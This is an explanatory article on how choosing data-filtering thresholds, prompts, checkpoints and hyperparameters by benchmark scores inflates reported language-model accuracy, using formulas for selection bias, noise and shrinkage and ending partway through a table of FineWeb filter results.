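# Choosing Settings on Validation Benchmarks and the Inflation of Reported Language-Model Scores

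## Validation sets, test sets and what a benchmark score measures

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Researchers publish these scores to show how good a finished model is, but they also use them earlier to decide how to build the model. When the same score is used for both purposes, it can overstate how good the model is.

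Suppose a team wants to clean a web corpus before training on it. A classifier gives every document a quality score, and the team has to choose the minimum score for keeping a document. The team makes ten versions of the corpus with different cut-offs, trains one small model on each, runs all ten models on the same benchmark and keeps the cut-off whose model scored highest. That model scored 62.1%, and the team reports this score in its paper.

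A score obtained this way is too high on average. Each of the ten scores reflects the quality of the filtered data plus some luck, and the model with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been lucky. The model did score 62.1%, and nobody cheated, but if the team tested it on a thousand new questions of the same kind, they should expect a lower score.

### Training, validation and test sets

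The standard defence in machine learning is to divide the examples into three sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to fit the training set. Researchers then compare alternative versions of the model on the validation set, also called the development set, and pick one. They keep the test set aside until they have made every choice, then report the model's score on it. Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test", so it is safer to check how a set was used than to rely on its label.

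*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes model building as two nested loops. The inner loop fits the parameters to the training data. The outer loop adjusts the hyperparameters, which the inner loop holds fixed, to improve an estimate of performance. Both loops fit the model to data, although people tend to think of only the inner loop as learning. The outer loop can therefore fit chance patterns in a small sample as well as real ones.

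In language-model work, a "setting" is anything chosen in the outer loop. Before training, a team sets its preprocessing thresholds (the cut-offs for keeping a document in the training data) and the proportions of web text, code and academic papers. It also chooses the architecture, the learning rate, the length of the run and the random seed, which determines the model's starting values. Training produces saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the team picks one. Evaluation has settings too, such as the wording of the prompt, the worked examples in it and the rule for extracting an answer from the model's output.

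These last choices can affect a score more than the rest. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, ran several models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the first style and 81.3% with the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. Since no style suits every model, there is good reason to try several, but keeping the one with the best score is a form of selection.

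### The score as a sample mean

How much luck does a score contain? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the supposition that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The quantity of interest is the accuracy $p$ that the model would have over the whole pool, and the benchmark score estimates it from $n$ questions. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. One such mark has variance $p(1-p)$, and the mean of $n$ independent marks has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error, the typical distance between the score and $p$, is the square root of that:

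$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice, the observed score replaces the unknown $p$. For a model that gets 60% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 1000} \approx 0.0155$, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 57% to 63%.

A thousand questions is a realistic sample size. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed a standard procedure for ten popular multiple-choice benchmarks that uses a random sample of 1,000 questions for five of them. They reasoned that variation from other sources, such as prompt formatting, would outweigh the precision gained from more questions. The standard error falls only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many questions. At 60% accuracy, it is about 0.4 percentage points on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a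 broad test of academic knowledge, and 3.8 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval.

The formula requires independent questions, which many benchmarks lack. In DROP, a reading test, many questions refer to the same passage, so a model that misreads one passage can lose several marks at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The pool of questions is also hypothetical, because benchmark authors write and filter their questions rather than drawing them at random. The standard error is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the questions had been drawn at random.

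### Item noise and run noise

Item noise is the variation in a score that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. It is easy to overlook because rerunning the evaluation does not reveal it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If both models are deterministic, every rerun gives the same scores, and the second model appears to be reliably ahead. But with another 100 questions from the same pool, each score would typically change by about 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

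Run noise comes from the random seed and the order in which the model saw its data during training. If the team in the example retrained its winning model on the same filtered corpus with a new seed, it would get a different model and a somewhat different score. The standard error above does not include this variation because it describes a single finished model.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured run noise in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* by training ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed used for their starting values. The standard deviation of scores across seeds was 0.80 points on ARC Challenge and 0.21 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the two benchmarks are 2.74 and 0.93 points, and dividing them by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 1.4 and 0.47. Run noise was therefore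 roughly half the size of item noise on both benchmarks, though it looks much smaller in the paper, which lists the standard deviations beside the 95% intervals. All ten models saw the training data in the same order, so the results leave out any run noise that comes from changing that order.

Scores also vary within a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the ARC Challenge accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained twenty such models, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that were noisy across those runs were mostly also noisy across the final checkpoints of one run, so a team can estimate the noise from checkpoints it already has, without more training.

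Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can be far less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks building new corpora because accuracy was not improving. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and the pattern looks more like an occasional collapse than small variation in every run. Still, the 7.7-point spread was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been trying to explain.

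Most pretraining studies lack the compute to repeat their runs with different random seeds. For example, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for nearly all its configurations, because the ordinary pretraining runs at 3 billion parameters alone took about 1.07 trillion tokens of text. In the one configuration repeated with three seeds, a measure of verbatim recall improved with two of them and got worse with the third.

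When a model samples its answers at random, its score also varies from run to run, which Wang calls prediction noise. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces it. No similar method reduces item noise on a fixed set of questions, but part of that noise cancels when models are compared on the same questions. Luck affects which model wins only if it differs from model to model. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, all ten models in the filtering example score higher, and this does not help any of them win.

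The score differences that decide a choice are often tiny by comparison. *ALRA* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate a larger one, compares several values for the number of candidate words that get special treatment in training. For its larger student model, the values 9, 15, 19 and 25 gave average validation accuracies of 40.67, 40.67, 40.73 and 40.69. The value 19 scored highest by 0.04 points, or one question in 2,500.

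### How language-model practice blurs the split

In a textbook example, the training, validation and test sets all come from one dataset. A language model is instead trained on web text and other large collections, then tested on benchmarks from dozens of unrelated projects. Each benchmark has its own splits, and teams don't have to use them as their makers intended.

The labels "validation" and "test" have drifted from their original meanings partly because some benchmarks have no public answers for their test split, so researchers use the validation split instead. Gu and colleagues make this a rule in their standard, and six of its ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag, are therefore scored on validation questions. This does no harm if the scores played no part in any choice. *ALRA* follows the same rule for four of its nine benchmarks. It compares designs on separate validation data, and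 its main results come from the last checkpoint of each run, even if an earlier one scored better. The public validation splits therefore played no part in choosing the checkpoint, and in that respect, at least, they served as test sets.

Teams also use test questions to make development decisions. The remaining four benchmarks in the standard, including ARC Challenge and MMLU, draw their questions from test splits, and Gu and colleagues intend the procedure for model development as well as published comparisons. A team that follows it to compare ablation runs, small training runs that differ in one design choice, is making that choice on the test split. According to Madaan and colleagues, people built these benchmarks to assess fully trained models and only later came to rely on them for training decisions.

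*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, separates development benchmarks from held-out ones unusually clearly. Its authors used a suite of 43 tasks to guide decisions about data and training, and the main part of that suite also appears in the tables that compare the finished models with their competitors. These are development benchmarks, whatever their splits are called, because their scores guided choices. The authors held out four other benchmarks, did not run their models on them before release, and list those results separately.

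Teams probably cannot do without development benchmarks. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) openly defends using them, because the team refined its training dataset through repeated retraining and needed some benchmark to tell which changes helped. The gains were larger on the benchmarks the team had watched than on those it had not. Some of that difference may be overfitting, but the unwatched benchmarks were also harder, so the size of the difference does not measure the effect of selection. Biderman and colleagues describe a less innocent, commercial incentive for developers to pick tasks and prompts that favour their own models, since a high score helps to attract customers and justify investment.

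### Regret and selection bias

The team with ten cut-offs can make two separate errors. It can choose the wrong cut-off, and it can report an inaccurate score for the one it chooses. Suppose the winning cut-off scored 62.1% but has a true accuracy of 60.0%, while another scored 60.9% and has a true accuracy of 61.0%. The team loses 1.0 point of true accuracy by choosing the first cut-off, and it overstates that cut-off's accuracy by 2.1 points.

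In symbols, let $\mu_i$ be the true performance of setting $i$, $X_i$ its validation score, and $k$ the setting with the highest score. Then

$$\text{regret} = \max_i \mu_i - \mu_k, \qquad \text{selection bias} = \mathbb{E}[X_k - \mu_k].$$

Regret is the true performance lost when noise leads to choosing a setting worse than the best one tried. Selection bias is the expected amount by which the chosen setting's validation score exceeds its true performance. This bias is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the 2.1 points above are only one outcome.

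If all ten cut-offs are equally good, regret is zero because no choice can be wrong, but the top score still overstates the winner's true performance. If one cut-off is better than the rest by far more than the noise, it wins nearly every time, and both regret and the overstatement are close to zero. Running the winner on a fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of its performance but doesn't reduce regret, because any better cut-off remains unused.

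Cawley and Talbot produced both effects in one experiment. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's hyperparameters on every one, step by step, to reduce its estimated error. The estimate kept falling, but the true error, which they could compute because they had generated the data, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. An optimiser adjusting many continuous values on 64 examples can overfit much more easily than a choice among ten cut-offs using 1,000 questions, so the size of the effect does not carry over to that case.

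*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on fine-tuning open models, contains a milder example of the first problem. In reasoning and in coding, the checkpoint from the first stage of training had the best score on the development benchmark, but later stages improved results on a harder benchmark that was not used to guide development. Anyone relying on the development score alone would have stopped training too early. The results may differ because the two benchmarks measure different things rather than because of noise.

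What counts as "true performance" depends on the team's claim. If the team claims that its cut-off is good, true performance is the average over many training runs with that cut-off, and a lucky seed is noise. If it claims only that the model it is releasing is good, a lucky seed may have produced a model that really is better, and that part of the gain is not an error. Item noise inflates the score in either case.

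Few papers report an estimate of the inflation. *PhysAI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that make decisions for drones, defines a measure of it called the optimism gap. A prompt and a temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, are chosen for each model on 35 development questions and then kept fixed for a set of held-out questions. The optimism gap is the difference between the two accuracies. With 35 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points, so chance can considerably affect the development score. A single gap is therefore a noisy estimate of the inflation, and it also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

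Selection bias comes from researchers' choice among scores, so it arises even if no model has seen a benchmark question. Contamination is a different problem, in which benchmark questions enter the training data and the model can learn the answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models that were deliberately trained on public benchmark questions and scored above 93% on MMLU, when the best model on a public leaderboard had 80.9%.

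Training on validation questions and using them to choose settings can both raise a validation score above the test score, so the cause of a gap can be hard to identify. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a public validation split of 498 questions and a private test split of 500. The paper treats a validation score far above the test score as evidence that a model has trained on the public questions. That inference is reasonable when the gap is large, but a developer who tried many prompts on the public split and kept the best would also produce a gap, usually a smaller one, without training on those questions.

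## Why the best of several noisy scores is too high

A score can be unbiased and still be too high on average once a team picks it for being the highest. Let $b$ be the setting that is truly best, with performance $\mu_b$. The winning score $X_k$ is at least as high as every other score, including $X_b$, and $X_b$ equals $\mu_b$ on average. The winner's true performance $\mu_k$, however, cannot exceed $\mu_b$. Together,

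$$\mathbb{E}[X_k] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_b] = \mu_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_k].$$

The left end is the average score that the team reports, and the right end is the average performance it gets. The distance between them is the selection bias. The part of that distance from $\mu_b$ down to $\mathbb{E}[\mu_k]$ is the expected regret, so selection bias is never smaller than expected regret. This holds for any distribution of errors, independent or not, but the size of the bias depends on the distribution and on any dependence between the errors.

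### Ten equally good settings

The simplest case has $K$ settings with the same true performance $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. Each score is then $X_i = \mu + sZ_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is $\mu$ plus $s$ times the largest of the $Z_i$, so

$$\text{selection bias} = s\,\kappa(K), \qquad \kappa(K) = \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)].$$

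For two settings, $\kappa$ is easy to find. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two standard normals is zero in expectation and the gap is $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$, so $\kappa(2) \approx 0.56$. For larger $K$, a computer can evaluate the integral

$$\kappa(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, K \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz,$$

in which one of the $K$ draws lands at $z$ (with density $\varphi$) and the other $K-1$ land below it (each with probability $\Phi(z)$). The last column of the table uses the standard error of 1.55 points from the filtering example, where each model answers 1,000 questions at about 60% accuracy.

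| Settings tried | $\kappa(K)$ | Bias in points when $s = 1.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.0 |

With ten equally good cut-offs, the winning score is too high by about 2.4 points on average. This bias rises in direct proportion to the noise but only slowly with the number of settings. Trying 100 cut-offs instead of ten adds only 1.5 points. A team could halve its bias by using 4,000 questions instead of 1,000, or by trying two or three cut-offs instead of ten. A common approximation, $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of settings, is accurate only for very large $K$. As Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four settings.

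In this case, the highest score is almost certain to be an overestimate. Each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true score, so the highest of $K$ independent scores lies above it with probability $1 - (1/2)^K$, which is 99.9% for ten settings.

Lucky answers accumulate fastest early in an evaluation. On 1,000 questions, a bias of 2.4 points amounts to 24 lucky answers. Luck in a count of correct answers grows with the square root of the number of questions, so after 250 questions the leading model already has about 12 lucky answers, which inflate its score by 4.8 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves more generally that the first fraction $\alpha$ of the steps (here, questions) contributes about $\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the final bias in the count. A team that chooses on a small subset of a benchmark to save compute therefore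 accepts a much larger bias in the score.

### Luck that all settings share

The 2.4-point figure is too high for the filtering example because all ten models answer the same questions, so their errors are not independent.

To include this, split each error into a shared part $c$ and a part $\eta_i$ that belongs to one setting. If the errors of any two settings have correlation $\rho$, the shared part has variance $\rho s^2$ and each separate part has variance $(1-\rho)s^2$. The shared part moves all scores together and averages zero, so only the separate parts produce bias:

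$$\text{selection bias} = s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\kappa(K).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, which reduces it from 2.4 points to about 1.1. The shared part of the noise can still move the reported score by about 1.4 points in either direction, but it does not raise the score on average.

A team can estimate $\rho$ from the answers it already has. Let $d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of two models answers correctly. If both have accuracy $p$, then $\rho = 1 - d/(2p(1-p))$. At 60% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means the two models disagree on 9.6% of the questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where language models rewrote their own instructions, a new prompt changed the outcome on roughly 3 to 20% of questions. Models trained on differently filtered data may well disagree more than one model does under two prompts. If they disagreed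 on 20% of questions, the bias for ten cut-offs would be about 1.5 points.

Run noise does not cancel in this way, because each cut-off gets its own training run. Suppose retraining with a new seed changes a model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Madaan and colleagues measured that spread on ARC Challenge, but some of it must be luck with the questions, so 0.8 is somewhat high. At a correlation of 0.8, the separate item noise is only 0.69 points. The two variances add up to $0.48 + 0.64 = 1.12$, so the combined noise is 1.06 points and the bias for ten equal cut-offs is 1.6 points. Run noise can therefore be larger than item noise in a comparison, even though it was smaller in a single score.

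### When the settings really differ

Real differences between settings reduce the bias, because a setting that is clearly better needs no luck to win. James Smith and Robert Winkler worked this out for business decisions in 2006, in a paper that gave the effect the name "optimizer's curse". They simulated a choice between three alternatives whose estimates had normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers first printed were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction with a larger bias that shrinks more slowly:

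| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the alternatives are one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is still too high by about half a standard error, whereas the original paper gave 0.22. Regret is largest when the differences between settings are about as large as the noise. It is zero in the first row, where every choice is equally good. In the second row, a wrong choice happens 27% of the time and loses at least 1 unit, so the expected regret is at least 0.27. In the last row, mistakes are so rare that expected regret falls to about 0.06.

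A team never knows the true gaps, but it can reason about their typical size. Suppose that the true performances of the settings vary around their mean with variance $\tau^2$, and that each score adds separate noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected true lead over the average setting is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \times (\text{its measured lead}).$$

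Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. The fraction of the lead that it keeps is near zero when the settings' true scores hardly differ, because almost the whole lead is then luck, and near one when they differ by far more than the noise.

The scores of the ten cut-offs have a noise variance of 1.12 and average 60.3%. The winner has 62.1%, a lead of 1.8 points over the average. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, so that $\tau^2 = 0.25$, the real share of that lead is $0.25/1.37$, or 18%, which comes to 0.3 points. The team should then expect an accuracy of about 60.6% from the winning cut-off. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead, 78% of the lead would be real.

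If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction pulls them towards the mean by the same fraction, so it changes the winner's expected performance but not which setting wins. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also change which setting wins. A reader's comment under the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with boxes of coins. One box has a precise label of 50. Nine others have labels that can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest of these is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box labelled 60 gets 5 fewer coins than if they had taken the box labelled 50. A team has the same problem if it trains some settings with five seeds and others with one.

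Other readers of the essay objected that the correction needs a prior, an assumption about how much the true values vary, and that nobody knows which prior to use. In tuning, the scores provide some of this information, because subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. Ten scores give only a rough estimate. In the example above, their variance would often fall between 0.7 and 2.0, so the estimated real share of the lead could be anywhere from zero to about 45%. The team could be fairly confident that most of the lead was luck, but not that the true figure was 60.6%.

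Smith and Winkler also recommended a Bayesian correction of this kind. Statisticians now use related methods on online experiments, where a company tests many changes and keeps the apparent winners. In tests at Meta, the method in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) removed more bias than earlier methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

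Hu and Tang tested the theory on language models. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of questions. They estimated the spread of true effects in separate pilot runs and predicted how far the first accepted change would overstate its gain.

| Questions used for selection | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
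|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 256 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

These averages cover 72 accepted changes, all from the first round, so no earlier decision had used the same questions. The agreement is weaker for single tasks. On the banking-query classification task, for example, the theory predicted a bias of 7.0 points for 16 questions, but the observed bias was 12.9. The theory seems to get the typical size of the bias right, but it probably can't correct a particular score precisely.

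### A lucky run and a good recipe

The 1.8-point lead in the filtering example has three sources, and they do not all disappear under the same test. Each source's expected share of the lead is proportional to its variance, so about 0.6 points come from questions that happened to suit the winning model, 0.8 from a lucky training run and 0.3 from a better cut-off.

If the team tests the same model on fresh questions, the first part disappears and the expected score drops from 62.1% to 61.5%. The model still benefits from its lucky training run. If another group then trains a new model with the same cut-off, that benefit disappears too, and the group should expect a score of 60.6%.

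A held-out benchmark can therefore confirm that a released model is good without showing whether the training recipe is good. A team that publishes the cut-off for others to use needs new training runs, however many questions it has tested the original model on. These runs should preferably use several seeds and include the rival cut-offs for comparison.

Medical statisticians made a related distinction about cross-validation, a method for small datasets. It divides the examples into parts, trains a model on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the average error describes the procedure for building a model, not one specific model, because each round trains a different one. A language-model benchmark score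 usually describes one model, but readers take it as evidence about the procedure.

### Tuning on data with nothing to learn

Selection bias is clearest in data where no setting can do better than chance. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated at least a thousand such datasets for each simulation. Each dataset had 40 samples, split evenly between two classes, and each sample had 6,000 random numbers in place of gene activity measurements. The numbers had the same distribution in both classes, so the true error of any classifier was 50%.

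In one study, researchers tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and kept the setting with the lowest estimated error. That error averaged 37.8% for a classifier that assigns each sample to the class with the nearest average, and 41.7% for a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary. On 20,000 new samples, both classifiers had an error of 50%. In over a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low.

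The formula explains the rough size of these biases. With 40 independent predictions at chance level, the standard error would be 7.9 points, so biases of 12.2 and 8.3 points are about 1.5 and 1.05 standard errors, which is what ten and four independent tries would produce. The search for the support vector machine covered many more settings than that, but similar settings make similar errors, so they count as far fewer independent tries. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has a fifth of this noise, so tuning a language model on it with the same number of tries produces a much smaller bias.

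Varma and Simon also showed that repeating the tuning inside each round of an outer cross-validation removes almost all of the bias. This procedure is called nested cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that the statistician Mervyn Stone had already described the procedure, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice.

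Researchers can select twice without noticing, first when they tune each method and again when they report the method that did best. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* treats these as separate sources of bias and finds that reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants gives a considerably optimistic result. Nested cross-validation of each method corrects only the bias from tuning. The bias from choosing the best method also remains when a language-model team tunes the learning rate for five filtering methods, tests each tuned model on fresh questions and then reports only the highest score.

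### Noise that changes the choice

On pure noise, every setting is equally bad, so a wrong choice does no harm. Cawley and Talbot showed that the harm can be serious on real data. They used 13 standard datasets to compare two versions of a classifier that relies on a measure of similarity between examples. The simple version uses one scale for all features, while the flexible version tunes a separate scale for each. Setting all these scales equal makes the flexible version identical to the simple one, so the flexible version's best possible performance is at least as good.

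After tuning, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version did on only one. On a dataset of heart patients, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion but had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version's additional scales gave the search more ways to fit chance patterns in a few hundred examples. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important in a tuning criterion as lack of bias. Bias that is equal for every setting doesn't change which one scores best, but a very noisy criterion often picks the wrong setting even if it is correct on average.

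The bias can also make one of several similarly good classifiers look better than the rest. Under a sound procedure, three classifiers had nearly identical average ranks across the 13 datasets: 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. Cawley and Talbot then re-evaluated only the first classifier, using a popular shortcut. The shortcut tunes separately on the first five divisions of the data into training and test sets, then tests the median settings on every division. The classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, and it appeared significantly better than the other two in a standard statistical test. Part of the improvement came from test examples that had influenced the tuning, and part came from using the median, which reduced the effect of chance in the five tuning runs.

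In another comparison, they tuned only two hyperparameters, once on all the data, and then estimated the error by cross-validation with those values fixed. On all 13 datasets, the estimate was lower than under the sound procedure, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. Competing methods in published papers often differ by similar amounts.

### How often tuning backfires

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measure how often a search discards a better setting for a worse one. At each step of the search, they call the setting with the lowest validation error so far the incumbent. Overtuning is the current incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point. It is positive when misleading validation scores have led the search to replace a better setting with a worse one. Regret is the current incumbent's test error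 minus the lowest test error of any setting tried, including those that were never the incumbent, so it is at least as large as overtuning.

Schneider and colleagues use another term, meta-overfitting, for the gap between the selected setting's test error and its validation error. Averaged over many searches, this gap is the selection bias. In one of their examples, it occurs without overtuning. A search tries two settings, the first with a validation error of 30% and a test error of 40%, the second with 20% and 35%. The validation errors are too low by 10 and 15 points, but the search still picks the setting with the lower test error. Schneider and colleagues consider meta-overfitting a side issue because tuning needs validation errors only to rank the settings. That is reasonable for someone who just wants a good model, but the gap matters when a paper reports the winning validation score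 as its result.

They reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, mostly on tabular data, that recorded both validation and test results. For each run, they divided the overtuning by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent had made over the first or default setting. A ratio of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of that gain, and a ratio above 1 means it ended with a worse setting than it started with.

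About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a ratio below 0.1. In about 10%, the ratio was above 1, meaning tuning had done harm. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which the best incumbent improved the test result by less than 0.001, because dividing by a number near zero makes the ratio meaningless. In many of the excluded runs, the first setting was already about as good as any later incumbent, so the search could easily have ended slightly below it. Tuning therefore did harm in at least 6% of all runs and possibly well over 10%, though the extra cases could involve only tiny losses.

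Overtuning also varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while two had it in more than half of their runs, with ratios above 1 in more than 15% of runs. In a closer analysis of one collection, larger datasets and repeated cross-validation made overtuning rarer and milder. Longer searches made it more likely, but this effect levelled off, much as $\kappa(K)$ does.

Tuning can lower test error even when it leads to overtuning. In another of the paper's examples, a search of ten settings ends with a test error of 22% after passing over a setting with 20%. Someone who tried only one setting could not overtune, but would have an error of 35%.

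### Selection and adaptation

The formulas so far assume that the team fixes its list of settings in advance, but many search programs use earlier scores to decide what to try next. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) distinguishes selection-based overfitting, which comes from picking the highest of many scores, from adaptive overfitting, which comes from proposing new settings that increasingly suit the particular validation set.

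They compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and tries settings it predicts will do well. They ran each method 100 times on 64 datasets, with 250 settings per run. To isolate the effect of adapting to earlier scores, they averaged the gap between validation and test scores over all settings proposed at a given step, whether or not they won. Picking a winner cannot affect that average, so any rise during the search must come from adaptation. Bayesian optimisation showed a significant rise on 41 of the 48 classification datasets but only 3 of the 16 regression datasets.

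The settings finally chosen by Bayesian optimisation had validation accuracies that were too high by an average of 3.3 points on datasets with two classes and 2.9 points on those with more. On one large dataset of census records, the overestimate was 2.2 points with a validation set of 500 examples. Validation accuracies for settings proposed near the end of that search were too high by only about 0.8 points on average, so most of the chosen setting's overestimate came from selection. The basic formula gives an overestimate of roughly 4.5 points for 250 independent and equally good settings at an accuracy of about 85%. The observed overestimate was plausibly smaller because the settings were scored on the same examples and differed in quality.

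The search method that inflates validation scores the most can still make the best choice. Bayesian optimisation inflated them more than random search did, but it found better models. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that two Bayesian optimisers were slightly more likely than random search to overtune but lost less when they did, and one of them had significantly lower regret.

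## Choosing data-filtering thresholds by benchmark scores

Makers of open web corpora choose thresholds as the team in the filtering example does, by training one small model per threshold and comparing benchmark scores. The threshold can apply to a classifier's output or to a simple statistic, such as the share of a document's lines that end in punctuation. All the models have the same architecture and are trained on the same number of tokens, the word fragments into which language models divide text. The team then applies the best-scoring threshold to the full collection, which can be hundreds of times larger than the data used to train each test model.

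Training takes so much compute that these searches are usually short. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, describe a competition in which teams filter a shared pool of web text and train on it with a fixed recipe. They estimate that training a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes 240 hours on one H100 processor, and one with 6.9 billion takes 3,700 hours. Few teams have the compute to try a hundred cut-offs. If a team tries five equally good cut-offs, the best score is too high by 1.2 standard deviations of the noise on average, and with sixteen it is too high by 1.8.

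Teams need benchmarks for this choice because a classifier only ranks documents and does not show where to cut. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse the usual method. A classifier learns to tell a small set of trusted texts from ordinary web pages, and an ideal classifier would give document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x) + p_{LQ}(x)},$$

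where $p_{HQ}$ and $p_{LQ}$ are the probabilities of the document among the trusted texts and in the web crawl. A document therefore scores high if it is typical of the trusted texts and also unusual for the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-scoring documents in a web crawl, keeping a smaller share each time. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, generally rose as the share shrank. But the models predicted most sets of trusted texts best at an intermediate share. A team that chose its threshold by how well the model predicts trusted text would therefore often keep more of the crawl than a team that chose it by ARC-Easy accuracy.

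### FineWeb's heuristic filters

FineWeb is a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents the filter choices in unusual detail.

They began with filters from C4, an older dataset. The most effective single filter dropped lines that did not end in punctuation, but it removed about 30% of tokens. The other C4 filters together did better than this one and removed only about 7%, so the team used those and looked for filters that would add the rest of the benefit while removing less text.

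For this search the team needed examples of good and bad text, which an earlier experiment had happened to produce. In that experiment, they had removed every page of a 2013 crawl that resembled a page in a later crawl. The 10% of the data that remained trained a worse model than the 90% they had removed, apparently because much of what appears only once on the web is advertising and lists of keywords. They used the remaining 10% as the bad example and the same crawl, with duplicates removed only within the crawl itself, as the good example.

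They computed more than 50 statistics on both versions and compared the histograms. Where the histograms differed clearly, they set a threshold to remove the range that was more common in the bad version. For example, pages on which fewer than 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common in the bad version. This produced 16 candidate pairs of a statistic and a threshold, several of which used variants of the same statistic.

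Only then did benchmarks come in. The team applied each candidate to a 2019 crawl, trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. They kept three filters:

| A document is removed if | Tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.1% | 42.85 |
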